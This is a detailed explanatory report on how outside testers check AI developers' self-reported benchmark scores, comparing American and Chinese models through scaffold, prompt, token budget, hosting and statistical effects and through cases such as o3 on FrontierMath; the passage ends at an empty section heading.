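# Independent checks of benchmark scores reported by Chinese and American AI developers

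## What a reported score is and what it takes to check one

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers, companies and governments use to compare AI models. The tasks might be science questions with four possible answers, or bugs in real software that the model has to fix. A company that releases a new model usually publishes a table of its results on many benchmarks. Most of these are self-reported scores, meaning the developer's own staff chose the tests, ran them and calculated the results. Outside groups check some of the scores for some models.

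The main American developers in this report are OpenAI (maker of the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and Meta (Llama and Muse). The main Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi), Z.ai, formerly Zhipu (GLM), MiniMax and ByteDance. The organisations that check scores include private groups and government bodies. Epoch AI is a research organisation that runs published benchmarks itself. The ARC Prize Foundation is a nonprofit that owns a series of puzzle tests called ARC-AGI. It accepts donations from AI companies and discloses them. Artificial Analysis is a firm that combines many tests into an index. The American and British governments each have a testing body: the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American standards agency NIST, and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

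### How a developer arrives at a number

Even after naming a benchmark, a developer may run only some of its tasks. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 bugs from open-source Python projects. The model edits the code, and automatic tests check whether the fix works. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch runs only 484 of the tasks because the other 16 do not work reliably on its machines, and OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5. The effect on the score is usually tiny. Leaving out Epoch's 16 would move GPT-5 Mini from 59.9% to 59.8% on the benchmark's public leaderboard.

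The next part of the test setup is the prompt, the text that gives the model its task. Epoch AI compared four public programs for running GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and found that each used a different prompt. The programs also differed in temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. When Epoch varied the prompt and temperature for OpenAI's gpt-oss model, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. Chance could explain that spread on a test with so few questions.

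Much more depends on the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, prompts and repeated attempts during a test. Epoch found that changing only the scaffold moves scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The difference is larger on CORE-Bench Hard, where a model has to reproduce the results of published research. Princeton HAL's *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*, a page from a university leaderboard, lists 33% for that model with a general-purpose scaffold and 42% with one built for the test. Princeton HAL's *Claude Code* lists 78% for the same model with Anthropic's own coding product as the scaffold.

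A score also depends on how many attempts the model gets at each task. A pass@1 score comes from one attempt per task, while pass@k counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model's launch in September 2026, gives both scores for SRE-Bench, a test of software reverse engineering. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 55.9% and 68.7%. Comparing one model's pass@1 score with another's pass@4 score could therefore create or hide a lead of more than ten points.

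A token budget limits how much text a model may read and write while solving a task (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). Epoch's budget on SWE-bench Verified is 2 million tokens of new text plus 20 million of stored text that the model rereads, and a model that exceeds either limit must submit its work as it stands. When Epoch overhauled its scaffold, test environments and token limits in February 2026 and reran key models, performance improved significantly. Terminal-Bench, a test of work at the command line, also limits time, processor and memory. Version 4.0 recalibrated these limits, which reduced timeouts and measurement noise.

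Finally, a check has to use the same version of the model as the reported score. Yicai Global's *China's AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 12.8 on the coding test DeepSWE as a preview and 62.7 in its official release. Anyone who tested the preview and compared the result with the official release's score would have found a gap of about 50 points, even if both scores were accurate.

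### One model, two scores

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show that two honest scores for the same model can be far apart. The test consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the model has to discover both the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two sets of runs on the same unpublished games. One set used ARC Prize's standard scaffold, which gives every developer's model the same minimal interface and keeps only the notes the model chooses to carry forward. The other used the Provider Adapter, a scaffold that relies on OpenAI's own features for managing a long conversation. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model works through a problem before acting.

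| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how ARC Prize's scaffold had held back GPT-5.6 Sol. The scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each turn. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized older messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

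Which figure is right depends on what one wants to know. ARC Prize defends the standard scaffold as the fair way to compare models from different companies, and holds that a truly general intelligence should manage without special support. The Provider Adapter comes closer to what OpenAI's customers get. Problems arise when a score from one is compared with a score from the other. OpenAI's launch table put Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, with a footnote on Astra's scaffold, and the comparison spread. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* ("harness" is another word for scaffold) pointed out that Sol's 7.8% came from the standard scaffold. The like-for-like comparison is therefore Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%. But TNW's headline overstates the scaffold's effect. Sol had the same two settings in July and still reached only 38.3%, so the newer model plainly accounts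 for a good part of the gain, even though Sol was tested on the public games, which ARC Prize considers harder than the unpublished ones.

The table also shows a less obvious way that scores can be inflated. OpenAI states that its published scores are "the maximum at any effort", and 99.9% is the highest of six results ranging from 96.7% to 99.9%. Each result comes from a single run, since ARC Prize does not average. Some of the variation is due to chance, so the highest result tends to overstate the model's performance.

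### Three ways to check

The most direct check is for an outside group to run the same benchmark on the same model and compare its score with the published one. If the scores differ, the settings are the first thing to examine, since any of the choices above could account for the difference. The checker may also have used a faulty copy of the model, or a different version from the one the developer tested. No one can say that the published score was wrong until these explanations have been ruled out. A checker also has to note which version of a claim is being tested, because developers can change figures after publishing them. TNW reports that *Fortune* found OpenAI had changed five figures in the Astra announcement after publication.

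A successful re-run does not show that the model has the skill, because a model that had memorised the answers would also reproduce its score. To detect memorisation, a checker needs fresh questions on the same skill, ideally from a held-out test, one whose questions stay unpublished so that models cannot have trained on them. A lower score on the fresh questions points to contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in the training data, though it may also mean that the new questions are harder. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified because of contamination. It made a check of this sort on ExploitBench, where models turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100% on the original test and 39.0% on a version built from flaws of the previous three months; Sol went from 78.5% to 5.5%. Exposure to the older flaws or a harder set of new ones could explain these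 drops, and the two scores alone are not enough to tell which.

Comparing a system's scores on public and unpublished test sets requires knowing in advance how difficult the two sets are relative to each other. ARC Prize publishes limits on how far apart the two scores may be for systems that outsiders submit. The limit is 3 points on ARC-AGI-2, where the two sets are closely matched. It is 10 points on ARC-AGI-1, because the public tasks are easier, and 15 points on ARC-AGI-3, because the public tasks are harder.

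A checker can also use a different test. Of the possible checks, this one gives the weakest evidence about honesty when results don't match, because two tests rarely measure quite the same thing. It does show how well a headline result generalizes. On Artificial Analysis's index, Astra scored 61.2 and Sol 60.9, though ARC-AGI-3 had placed them more than fifty points apart on the standard scaffold. Both results can be correct, but they suggest very different amounts of progress from Sol to Astra.

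### How much of a score is chance

A mismatch between a reported score and an independent check should be interpreted only if it is larger than chance would produce. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger imaginary pool of similar questions. The score on the sample estimates the score on the pool. The typical error in that estimate, called the standard error, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions.

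For a score of 90% on GPQA Diamond, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/198), or about 2.1 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from roughly 86% to 94%. For the gap between two such models, the errors combine to √(2.1² + 2.1²), or about 3.0 points, so the gap must be about 6 points to be statistically significant. Comparing the models question by question lowers this threshold, because they tend to get the same questions wrong. If their results correlate at 0.5, a value Miller uses for illustration, the threshold falls to about 4 points. A lead of 2 or 3 points is below both thresholds, so it is weak evidence that one model is better.

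Leading models' scores now fall well inside that range. OpenAI's launch table lists six of these models on GPQA Diamond, with scores from 92.6% to 96.0%, a difference of about seven questions. By the simple formula, even the top and bottom models do not differ significantly. A question-by-question comparison might barely show a significant difference, but it can't be done from a table of totals. The formula probably also overstates the precision of such a small test, since *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that error bars of this type are usually much too narrow when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred questions.

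Miller separates two sources of error, the choice of questions and random variation in the model's answers. Repeating the test reduces only the second. In a worked example with question difficulty spread evenly, four answers per question halve the total variance, and no number of repeats can remove more than two thirds of it. A re-run uses the same questions as the original, so the choice of questions can't make their scores differ, and two well-averaged results should agree more closely than the 2.1 points suggest. Single runs agree less closely, especially on tests where the model takes many steps. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks from three models and two scaffolds. The pass@1 score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. Small differences early in an attempt grew into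 different strategies.

A check that finds no significant difference can still miss a small one. Epoch AI compared its own GPQA Diamond scores with published ones for eight models, including GPT-5, Grok 4, DeepSeek R1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3, and found no significant differences. DeepSeek had reported 71.5% and Epoch measured 71.7%. But with standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, the comparison could only have detected a discrepancy of about 4 to 6 points or more. Of the seven scores that developers had reported themselves, six were higher than Epoch's, by 0.4 to 2.8 points. Chance alone would produce a split that uneven about one time in eight. The result rules out gross exaggeration on this test, but both American and Chinese companies could still have inflated their scores slightly.

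### Who is able to check

Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run their parameters, the numbers that determine a model's output, whereas most leading American models are closed, and outsiders can use them only through the developer's service or approved hosts. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) counted more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release powerful models openly. The pattern held through 2026. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reported the release of Kimi K3's weights in July, and in November People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) reported the same for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Both outlets belong to the Chinese state and promote its policy of open release, but a release is easy to confirm because anyone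 can download the files.

There are exceptions on both sides. In April 2026, Alibaba released Qwen3.6-Plus only as a hosted service and Z.ai kept GLM-5-Turbo closed. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* attributed this shift to the need to make money. By July, Alibaba was promising to release the weights of its next large model, Qwen3.8. ByteDance has always kept its models closed, according to the Taipei Times (2026), although Meinhardt and colleagues list it among the companies pursuing open models. American open-weight models include OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Meta's Llama family.

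A tester who has a model's weights can rerun a test on exactly the same version months later, without the developer's knowledge. Held-out questions also stay safe because they never leave the tester's machines. With a closed model, the tester has to send the questions to the developer's servers. ARC Prize requires companies to agree to retain nothing, but still calls its main test set "semi-private" because some leakage is possible.

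Some open models are far too large to run on an ordinary computer. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which fill 1.4 terabytes at half a byte each. Many checkers therefore rent a copy from a hosting company, and Epoch found that the choice of host affects scores on open models more than anything else. Some hosts cut answers short or returned empty ones, and one ignored the setting for reasoning effort, so a poor score from a rented copy may be the host's fault.

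The weights also don't reveal what a model was trained on. Fudan University's *From Technology Race to Multidimensional Game* (2026), a summary of Stanford's annual AI Index, reports that 80 of 95 notable models released in 2025 came without their training code, and that only four were fully open-source. For nearly all models, downloadable or not, outsiders have to infer from the model's behaviour whether it was trained on the benchmark questions.

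## Re-running published tests on downloadable models

Anyone with enough hardware can repeat a Chinese company's tests on the weights it released. Outsiders have mostly reproduced the published scores on question-and-answer tests, where the scaffold (the software around the model) hardly matters. But their scores have been lower than the published ones, for both Chinese and American models, on tests where the model works as an agent, taking many steps with tools.

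### Scores that came back

CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, running the downloaded weights on its own cloud servers. CAISI (2026) states that it reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions. DeepSeek had published 90.1%, and CAISI got 90.4% with a standard error of 2.1 points. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reported that CAISI had also matched Z.ai's scores on GPQA Diamond and on AIME 2026, a high-school mathematics competition. CAISI gives its own GPQA Diamond score, 91.4%, but no figure for AIME 2026. CAISI also doesn't say how close a result must be to count as reproduced.

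In both cases CAISI was checking its own installation for errors more than it was checking the company, so it treated the published score as correct and looked for agreement. Epoch AI describes the same routine among testers who rent open models, who try one host after another until they replicate known scores. This favours matches, because testers look for mistakes and try again only when they fall short of the published score. The matches still count as evidence, because honest debugging can raise a model's score on a multiple-choice test only so far.

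Some scores agreed even though nobody had set out to reproduce them. In a December 2025 comparison of seven models, CAISI lists DeepSeek R1 at 72.6% on GPQA, close to DeepSeek's own 71.5% and Epoch's 71.7%. Scores for American models agree about as closely. DeepSeek's launch table for V4 Pro lists Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at 91.3% on GPQA Diamond, and CAISI measured 91%.

An earlier re-run came from Hugging Face, the company that runs the main website for sharing open models. Soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Hugging Face started Open-R1, a project to rebuild the parts of R1's training that DeepSeek had not published. Hugging Face first tried to match DeepSeek's scores. *Open-R1* gives results on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition math problems, for six "distilled" models, which are smaller Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers.

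| Distilled model | DeepSeek's score | Hugging Face's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 83.9 | 81.6 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 7B | 92.8 | 91.8 | −1.0 |
| Qwen 14B | 93.9 | 94.2 | +0.3 |
| Qwen 32B | 94.3 | 95.0 | +0.7 |
| Llama 8B | 89.1 | 85.8 | −3.3 |
| Llama 70B | 94.5 | 93.4 | −1.1 |

Hugging Face counted this as a successful reproduction, which seems fair. Its scores average 1.1 points lower than DeepSeek's, though two of the six are higher. The 3.3-point gap on Llama 8B is harder to attribute to chance, since both sides used the same 500 problems, but a small difference in settings could produce it. The table does not include R1 itself, which is many times larger than any of the six. Hugging Face also noted that these models give long answers. R1's averaged 6,000 tokens in one large dataset, and some ran past 20,000, so a tester who sets the length limit too low will cut off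 answers before the model reaches its conclusion.

R1 then went through peer review, a different kind of check, before *Nature* published *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, R1 is thought to be the first major language model to undergo peer review. One of the referees, Lewis Tunstall, works at Hugging Face. After the referees commented, DeepSeek toned down passages that described the model in human terms and clarified technical details, including the kinds of training data it used.

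Referees judge whether a paper explains its methods and whether its conclusions follow. They don't normally rerun the experiments, and the changes Scientific American reports concern wording and disclosure. Outsiders learned more from the review about how DeepSeek got its numbers, but the review did not include a second measurement. Some critics think DeepSeek still disclosed too little. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a post promoting a commentary in the journal *Discover Artificial Intelligence*, objects to unclear disclosure of the training data and doubts that others could reproduce the work.

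A successful re-run on downloaded weights shows that the company did not invent the score or need a stronger private version to get it, and that outsiders know enough about the settings to reproduce it. It can't rule out memorised answers, and it doesn't assess the company's choice of tests. DeepSeek's selection put V4 Pro level with American models about two months old, while CAISI's put it about eight months behind, even though the two agreed on GPQA.

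These confirmations also cover few of the published results. CAISI reproduced one published result for V4 Pro, while DeepSeek's launch table has more than fifteen. For Kimi K3, the largest of the Chinese releases, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports only a selection of cyber tests, which the two bodies attribute to how the model was hosted. It includes no re-runs of the tests behind Moonshot's own figures.

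### SWE-bench Verified

Outside results differ much more from developers' results on SWE-bench Verified, the test of 500 bugs in real software. The table below compares the two for nine models. The developers' figures for the 2025 models come from their launch announcements and model cards (the descriptions published with a model's weights). The figures for V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 come from AlphaNeural's copy of DeepSeek's V4 launch table. CAISI gives V4 Pro's score to one decimal place in its GLM-5.2 assessment but Opus 4.6's only as a whole number, so the shortfall for Opus 4.6 is approximate.

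| Model | Country | Developer's score | CAISI's score | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | US | 74.9 | 63.0 | 11.9 |
| Opus 4 | US | 72.5 | 66.7 | 5.8 |
| gpt-oss | US | 62.4 | 42.6 | 19.8 |
| Opus 4.6 | US | 80.8 | 79 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | China | 49.2 | 25.4 | 23.8 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | China | 57.6 | 44.6 | 13.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | China | 66.0 | 54.8 | 11.2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | 71.3 | 56.2 | 15.1 |
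| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 80.6 | 73.6 | 7.0 |

CAISI scored every model below its developer's figure, by an average of 9.8 points for the American models and 14.0 for the Chinese ones. The difference of about 4 points is weak evidence that the two groups differ, because it is smaller than its standard error of roughly 5 points. The standard error is large because there are few models and the shortfalls vary widely, from about 2 to 20 points for the American models and about 7 to 24 for the Chinese ones.

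The largest shortfalls have particular causes. DeepSeek tested R1 with Agentless, a program that takes the model through the fixed steps of finding the faulty code, writing several fixes and picking one. CAISI treats the benchmark as an agent task, in which the model decides what to do next, and R1 had little training for that. DeepSeek's own scores for R1-0528, an update of R1, differ widely between the two methods. It first reported 57.6%, using Agentless. When it launched V3.1 in August 2025, it reported 44.6% for R1-0528 working as an agent, which matches CAISI's score.

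Reasoning effort probably explains the shortfall for gpt-oss. OpenAI's 62.4% is for high effort. CAISI probably used a lower setting, since its GPQA score for the model was 71.2%, while Epoch got 74 to 80% at high effort under various prompts. Excluding R1, R1-0528 and gpt-oss reduces the average shortfall to 6.5 points for the American models and 11.1 for the Chinese models, but barely changes the difference between the two countries.

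In its 2026 evaluations, CAISI notes that its SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', "likely due to system prompt, scaffolding, and token budget differences". It does not report an experiment to test this explanation, but other results can be used to check parts of it.

If the scaffold caused the shortfall, the shortfall should disappear on tests that don't need one, as it did for R1. CAISI's GPQA score for that model was a point above DeepSeek's, while its SWE-bench score was 24 points below. A faulty copy of the model would probably have lowered both. The shortfalls for Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-5, 15.1 and 11.9 points, are also close to the 15- and 11-point differences that Epoch got by changing only the scaffold. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reproduces Epoch's chart, in which the two models' scores range from about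 55% to 72% across three scaffolds. Moonshot's 71.3% for Kimi K2 Thinking is near the top of that range, and CAISI's 56.2% is near the bottom.

Other testers have seen the same thing with American models. gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a blog post on Epoch's results, notes that GPT-5.1 scored 68% on Epoch's scaffold, against the 76.3% that OpenAI had reported. Fewer testers have run a model on its developer's own scaffold. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, did so with GPT-5.4, running it in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that this reproduced OpenAI's published numbers. Nobody appears to have tested the Chinese models in the table on the scaffolds that DeepSeek and Moonshot used, which would be the most informative missing test.

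The token budget is harder to assess. CAISI allows 500,000 "weighted" tokens per SWE-bench task. Each token the model writes counts in full, and each new token it reads counts 23%. A further 2% of all input is added, including text the software resends at every turn. If each turn adds 800 tokens of reading and 200 of writing, then after 100 turns the model has written 20,000 tokens and read 80,000 new ones, and the software has sent about 5 million input tokens in total. The weighted total is 20,000 + 18,400 + 100,000, or about 138,000 tokens. After 200 turns it is about 477,000, nearly the whole budget, because the total input has quadrupled.

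A model that reasons at length can run out of tokens much sooner. Writing 500,000 tokens would use up CAISI's budget but only a quarter of Epoch AI's 2 million, a limit that Epoch AI says models almost never reach. CAISI's budget may therefore penalise models that write a lot, as DeepSeek's have. But CAISI doesn't publish how many attempts ran out of tokens, so it isn't possible to say how much the budget lowered any model's score. The GPT-5.1 result suggests that a larger budget alone does not close the gap.

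Missing tasks make little difference here either. CAISI ran 489 of the 500 tasks in its 2026 evaluations, and leaving out the other 11 could lower a score of 80% by at most half a point.

The setup can therefore explain why all the scores are lower, and it may explain why the Chinese ones are lower still. Epoch found that scaffolds matter more for weaker models, and the Chinese models in the table were mostly weaker than the American ones of the same date. In Epoch's scaffold comparison, Kimi's score also moved 4 points more than GPT-5's, which is about the size of the difference between the countries. But the numbers would look much the same if Chinese developers had searched a little harder for favourable settings, so the table can't show which explanation is right. It does make gross fabrication unlikely, since there is no reason to expect made-up scores to fall within the range that ordinary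 changes of scaffold produce.

The choice of setup still matters for claims about who is ahead. DeepSeek's launch table gives V4 Pro 80.6% and Opus 4.6 80.8%. When CAISI ran both with the same scaffold and budget, V4 Pro scored 73.6% and Opus 4.6 scored 79%. CAISI's standard error for V4 Pro is 2.8 points, so a 5-point lead could be partly or wholly due to chance. Even so, CAISI's comparison is like for like, whereas DeepSeek's table may combine scores from different setups. Neither setup can show how much training on these public bugs raised the models' scores.

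### Prompts and compressed weights

Prompts can affect scores even on tests without a scaffold. CAISI ran its mathematics tests with a prompt that Z.ai recommends for GLM-5.2. The prompt has the model give an explanation, then an exact answer, then a confidence score between 0% and 100%, and contains no mathematical advice. Without it, GLM-5.2's results were 5 to 10% lower. CAISI doesn't explain the drop, but one plausible reason is that the scoring program can find a clearly labelled answer more easily.

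With the prompt, GLM-5.2 scored between 95.5% and 98.6% on three sets of competition problems, about the same as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. A drop of 5 to 10% would have put it behind them. That drop is only two or three problems on the shortest set, which has 30, and three to six on the longest, which has 58. A tester who used a standard prompt in good faith could have concluded that Z.ai's model was weaker at mathematics than the American ones, even though part of the difference came from the form of the answer.

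Testers also have to decide how precisely to store the model's parameters. Quantization compresses a model by storing each parameter in fewer bits. FP16, a common format, uses 16 bits, FP8 uses 8 and INT4 uses 4, so an INT4 copy takes up about a quarter of the memory of an FP16 copy. Rounding the parameters can make the model's answers worse. CAISI ran the FP8 version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its customers. CAISI reproduced the GPQA and AIME scores partly to check that the compression had not seriously degraded the model.

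GPQA alone would be a weak test of whether compression lowers a model's scores. CAISI's standard error on it was 2 points, so a loss of 2 or 3 points could easily go unnoticed, and compression may do more damage in long answers than in short ones. Moonshot checks for this problem with AIME problems from another year, because they make the model write at length. CAISI's match on AIME 2026 is therefore more reassuring than its match on GPQA, though it would be more reassuring still if CAISI had published the number.

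Some recent Chinese models are released already compressed. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2-Thinking* describes Moonshot's model as natively INT4. According to 4o4 AI's *DeepSeek V4 a million token context that agents can actually use*, DeepSeek released the V4 models meant for ordinary use with 4-bit numbers in the "expert" layers, which hold most of the parameters, and 8-bit numbers elsewhere. Running these weights as released adds no further compression loss, but a hosting company might add some by compressing them again to save money.

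### What the host adds and leaves out

Besides returning truncated or empty answers, some of the hosting companies Epoch tested refused requests when they were busy. Epoch counted a request as a wrong answer if it still failed after several retries, which lowered some hosts' scores substantially. Hosts did noticeably worse with GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, than with the more established Qwen3. The worst time to measure an independent score is therefore the first weeks after a release, when public interest in it is greatest.

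The way a tester connects to a model can affect its score as much as the choice of host. MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test of customer-service tasks, between its own interface and the standard one that most testing software uses. OpenAI reported a difference of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified for a similar change.

A case from 2025 shows how a good model can fail when run outside its developer's own service. vLLM is a free program that many companies use to run open models. Its *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how one user tested whether vLLM could match Moonshot's service at tool calls, the structured requests a model sends to software to do something, such as run a search. He used a test of 4,000 requests that Moonshot had published. On Moonshot's service, Kimi K2 made 1,286 valid tool calls and no malformed ones. The downloaded model, run on vLLM, made 218 valid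 ones.

The user traced the failures to three faults in how vLLM and the model's files worked together:

- vLLM left out the marker that tells the model to begin its reply, so Kimi often carried on the user's text instead of answering.
- When an earlier message in the conversation was empty, vLLM converted it into a different data format, and a stray piece of code ended up in the prompt.
- vLLM discarded usable tool calls if their labels departed slightly from Moonshot's format. Moonshot's service avoids this by correcting the labels in the conversation before the model sees them.

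Moonshot corrected its files for the first two, and the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000 without any change to the weights. More than 300 calls were still invalid. In some of these, the model had tried to use tools that the request did not include. Moonshot's service has a component called the Enforcer, which prevents this by restricting what the model can write, and vLLM had no equivalent. Part of the performance Moonshot measured on its own service therefore came from software that was not in the download, so an outsider could run the released weights correctly and still get a lower score.

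Moonshot uses this kind of comparison to check hosts publicly. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) explains that Kimi K2's performance varied between hosts and that customers had no easy way to tell. The test sends each host the same prompts and, according to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, compares its tool calls with those from Moonshot's service. Moonshot released a broader version with Kimi K2.6 in 2026. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* says that users had often reported odd benchmark scores since the release of K2 Thinking. The company traced a significant portion of these to wrong settings for temperature and a related control on word choice. It then found that outside hosts and its own service produced very different results on another benchmark, and further tests showed that such differences were widespread.

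The new version has six parts. The first checks that a host applies the required settings, and the host must pass it before continuing. Two tests use images, one uses the long AIME problems, one compares tool calls, and the last is SWE-bench. Moonshot publishes reference scores from its own service for three of them, including 98.4% on AIME 2025, averaged over 32 runs. The whole set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each, so a hosting company or a well-funded research group could run it, but most individuals could not.

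Independent testers can use these checks to find out whether a low score comes from the host. The checks don't verify Moonshot's published results, because they compare every host with Moonshot's own service. Moonshot also competes with these hosts for customers, so it benefits when they look unreliable. Most of the test is public, so others can repeat the comparison and see whether a host is at fault. Moonshot has not released the SWE-bench part, however, because it depends on a separate environment for running code. Testers therefore can't use Moonshot's check to find out why outside scores for Kimi on that benchmark have fallen 15 points short.

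## Scores checked by the owners of a test and by independent testers

Some of the most informative checks of both closed and open models come from organisations that run their own test and keep its questions unpublished. In three cases, their result was very different from the developer's: OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath, Alibaba's Qwen3 on ARC-AGI-1 and GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3.

If testers can't reproduce a published score even under the developer's own conditions, the developer made an error. If the developer and the testers used different models, settings or questions, both scores may be right. A correct score can still be an overstatement if the developer presents it so that people expect better performance than they will get. These labels apply in the same way to American and Chinese companies, and more than one can apply to a single case.

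### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems, written by more than 60 mathematicians, that Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. Most answers are large whole numbers or complicated expressions, so lucky guesses are rare. On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved 25.2% of the problems. No earlier model had solved more than 2%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. Epoch tested it within days, and it solved close to 10% of the problems, according to Crouse (2025) in *OpenAI's o3*.

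A smaller model, o3-mini, had a similar gap. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes OpenAI's claim that o3-mini solved over 32% of the problems at high effort when it could run Python code. Epoch got 11%.

Chance can't explain a 15-point gap for o3, since the standard error of the difference is under 4 points. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a better scaffold, more computing power or different questions. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* reports that Epoch pointed to a November 2024 version of the test with 180 problems, while Epoch's own run used 290 problems from February 2025.

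The choice of questions probably explains only part of the gap. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems means o3 solved about 45. If the larger set contains all 180, o3 would have scored 15.5% (45/290) on it even if it had failed all 110 added problems. OpenAI's figures for o3-mini also support this. Epoch sorts the problems into three difficulty tiers, and OpenAI reported over 28% on the hardest tier, not far below the model's overall score. A larger share of easy questions would raise the overall score but not the score on the hardest tier.

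The amount of computing used probably matters more. OpenAI's December results also included a lower-bound score, which BusinessGhana notes was in line with Epoch's. If that score came from the same model using less computing, as seems likely, the difference in computing explains most of the gap.

A later experiment shows that effort can change a score this much. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in a single run and 46% at least once in 32 runs. A system that makes 32 attempts and submits its most common answer would probably score between the two. Letting the model write more in a single attempt helps less. When Epoch raised the token budget tenfold, GPT-5's score rose from 25% to 29%.

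ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed the released o3 was also a different model from the December preview. OpenAI had tuned the released model for chat, added image input, and no longer offered the preview's level of computing power. Gülen's *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”* (2025) quotes OpenAI describing the model as "tuned for speed".

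ARC Prize tested both versions on unpublished tasks from ARC-AGI-1, in which a model works out a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new grid. The two versions' effort levels don't correspond.

| Model | Computing effort | ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, December 2024 | low | 76% |
| o3 preview, December 2024 | high | 88% |
| Released o3, April 2025 | low | 41% |
| Released o3, April 2025 | medium | 53% |

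The preview's high setting used 172 times as much computing as its low one, according to ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2024). The high setting scored about 12 points higher. The released model at medium effort scored 23 points below the preview's lower result, but both the model and the amount of computing had changed. OpenAI had also trained the preview on part of the public ARC-AGI-1 data. Only OpenAI could separate these causes, by running the preview at the released model's settings.

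ARC Prize also tested the released o3 at high effort, but the model returned answers to only 37 of 100 tasks. It got 82% of those right, which would have appeared to match the preview's score. Counting the missing answers as wrong would give about 30%. ARC Prize kept the result off its leaderboard because the tasks answered first tended to be easier.

On FrontierMath, Epoch's score was about 60% lower than OpenAI's for o3 and 66% lower for o3-mini. Epoch's explanation for the o3-mini gap didn't include a change of model, which suggests that the change of model wasn't the main cause of the o3 gap. Effort and scaffold are more likely to account for most of both gaps.

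The o3 scores therefore differed mainly because they were measured under different conditions. There is no sign that OpenAI made up its score, but the headline figure was an overstatement because it described an expensive setup that customers never got. ARC Prize's *Which AI reasoning model is best* argues that developers should always report cost beside accuracy, since they can raise accuracy by using more computing.

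### OpenAI's access to the FrontierMath questions

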